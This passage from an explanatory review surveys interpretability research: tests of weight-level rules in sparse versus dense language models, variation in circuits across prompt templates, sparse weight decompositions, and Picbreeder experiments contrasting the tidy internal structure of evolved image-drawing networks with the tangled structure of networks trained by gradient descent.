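A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, and if switching the weight on everywhere *except* where the rule applied recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the positions in the text, which excludes rules like "always". The last column of the table gives the share of non-zero weights whose rules held reliably on ten further samples of text.

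| Model | Share of weights set to zero | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Python code | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories make the best comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model has far fewer weights to explain, and the share explained is about six times that of the dense model. If 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and 9.6% of the rest are explained, then about 1.8% of all its weights are non-zero and unexplained, compared with 98.5% in the dense model.

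Still, most non-zero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. About a quarter of the most influential ones passed. Part of the difference between the sparse and dense models may also arise because almost no single weight in a dense model has a large effect, and a tiny effect is hard to distinguish from noise. A rule of this kind also describes only *when* a weight matters, so an analyst would still need to work out what the weight does.

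### Different prompts, different circuits

A sparse model might have small circuits because it uses one general method where a dense model uses several. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) by writing the same task in different templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for the changing words. They found a separate circuit for each example and measured how many connections the circuits shared.

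In GPT-2, a dense model, the templates for choosing between singular and plural verbs fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped a lot, but those from different groups had almost no connections in common. The difference can matter in practice. In one case, the team took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and used it to change the model's answer on another, and the model then favoured a singular verb.

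They repeated the overlap measurements on the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had released, using templates for two unrelated coding tasks, one of which was closing a string with the right quotation mark. The sparse models also used different circuits for different templates. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, to about the same level as the overlap between templates in the quotation-mark task.

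Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining weights in a very sparse model may serve more purposes, but they leave the question open. If they do, higher overlap wouldn't mean that the model had merged several methods into one. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different connections can be interchangeable, so low overlap alone doesn't establish that the methods differ. Even so, an explanation based on one template, such as the nine-connection circuit, may not cover every way of writing the task.

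### Sparse descriptions of existing dense models

Training a new sparse model doesn't directly explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark after a double one. The same approach had a weaker effect on a task about when a line of code ends in a colon. So the two models seem to store related information, but this is an early test on two tasks.

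Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices:

W ≈ AB, with most entries of A and B equal to zero

Each number in the middle of this product is computed from a few inputs and contributes to a few outputs, so a circuit search can keep or remove it as a unit. In GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units reproduced the model's behaviour on a task with fewer connections than circuits from competing methods. The comparison included only replacements that predicted text almost equally well before the search. Splitting W exactly into two dense matrices didn't give the same advantage.

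This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how researchers describe a network, since the description changes while the behaviour stays nearly the same. A circuit with fewer connections may still be hard for a person to understand, which limits this evidence as it does other evidence based on circuit size.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A clear example of networks that behave the same but work differently inside comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. Each image was produced by a small neural network that took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour, so the image shows the network's output for every possible input. People can also view the activity of each hidden neuron as a picture.

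A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation of images with random changes. The networks started small, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed their weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue from it.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network from Picbreeder that draws a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained that architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' images look identical.

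The hidden neurons of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons show irregular patches with fine detail that has little to do with a skull, and the two sides don't match until the output layer.

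Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time to see how the image changed. In the evolved network, changing some single weights opens the mouth or closes one eye, and the picture usually remains a skull. In the other network, every weight change they tried distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation and the other network's a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of a network handle what should be one concept, and "entangled" means that changing one thing also changes unrelated things.

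They considered whether the second network might be organised just as tidily, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons, as when two features lie at 45° to the neurons. They looked along the directions of greatest variation and found no such organisation. The disorder also appeared with a butterfly and an apple, and in networks that used only ReLU neurons.

They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got ten when it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese. A model with one general method for adding objects shouldn't make this mistake. GPT-4 no longer made it, but a correct answer doesn't establish that the model has a single method, because the skull network trained by gradient descent had this problem even though it got every pixel right.

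### Search path, wiring or size

The two skull networks share an architecture, so the total number of possible weights can't explain the difference between them. The readable solution was available to gradient descent, but it found a different one. However, most of the possible connections in the evolved network have a weight of zero, so the two networks may differ greatly in how many weights they use.

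In another experiment relevant to both parts of the common account, Kumar and colleagues tried to train the evolved network in its original form, with only the connections that evolution had given it. All three runs got stuck at poor solutions. The layered version, which has many more connections, trained easily but reached a disordered solution that was hard to read. The extra connections made training easier, as part (a) claims. This doesn't prove that they also caused the disorder, because gradient descent never produced a successful small network for comparison.

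Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the search path. The skull image's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent moved directly towards the final image and could learn the left and right sides separately. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) supports this account. They used NEAT with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, so the evolutionary algorithm alone was not enough to produce compact networks.

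*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, replaced the human visitors. The models chose parent images, published images and continued from one another's work. They were told to look for familiar objects but were given no target picture. One run produced a rough skull, and the team changed single weights in the network that generated it. Even the weights with the largest effects changed the image fairly smoothly, and most of the altered pictures still resembled skulls, but no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye.

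This suggests that human taste isn't essential for a fairly orderly network. But as Earle and colleagues acknowledge, the result can't separate the effect of the search path from other possible causes. They used NEAT, whose networks grow during the search, whereas gradient descent had worked on a fixed architecture. Their skull was also a different, simpler picture, so its network didn't have the same behaviour as the two it was compared with.

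Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested the effect of the wiring instead. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, gave most of the remaining weights new random values, and trained them by gradient descent. Some neurons became symmetric, but the result depended heavily on the training settings and never matched the original network. The wiring therefore seems to help but not to be enough on its own.

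They also pruned a densely connected network from 5,477 weights to 343 by finding pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly the same activity, deleting one of each pair, and retraining the rest. They scored the result by changing each remaining weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the right object. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods, including the one from the lottery ticket experiments, scored zero on all three images, while removing similar neurons gave scores above zero.

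If that comparison is sound, the number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because networks with equally many weights got different scores. The scores need some caution, though, because a network that no longer draws a recognisable skull would also score zero, however orderly its neurons are, and because the scores rose when a better optimiser reduced the training loss. For each image, the score also peaked at a particular depth and fell when Do and colleagues added or removed layers.

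A more direct way to test whether gradient descent can find an orderly solution in the same architecture is to reward it for doing so. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the activity of the first one's neurons and then reconstruct it. The first network minimised

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. A regular pattern is easier to compress than an irregular one, so the extra term favours regular neurons. The team rescaled each neuron's activity before compression, because otherwise the network could reduce the error just by making all its activity smaller. They also trained the compressor only on the activity it already reconstructed best. If it had learned to reproduce the irregular patterns too, the first network would have had less reason to change them.

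Every network had the same architecture and was trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary training again gave irregular neurons. With the extra term, the best runs had many more symmetric neurons, and some neurons clearly showed the butterfly's main shape. Not every random start worked, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Readability was judged by eye, without a score.

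Sheppard and colleagues tested their method on division modulo 97, which a small transformer can memorise long before it learns to solve new problems. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The fastest version of their method took 8,000. This is evidence that regular activity can help a network find a general solution, but the team didn't test whether the transformers that learned faster were easier for people to explain.

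The butterfly experiment is better evidence about the effect of size, because the number of possible weights stayed the same while the neurons became more regular. One version of the method produced many redundant neurons with nearly the same symmetric pattern. Someone studying that network would have to look at more neurons than necessary, but could understand many of them quickly.
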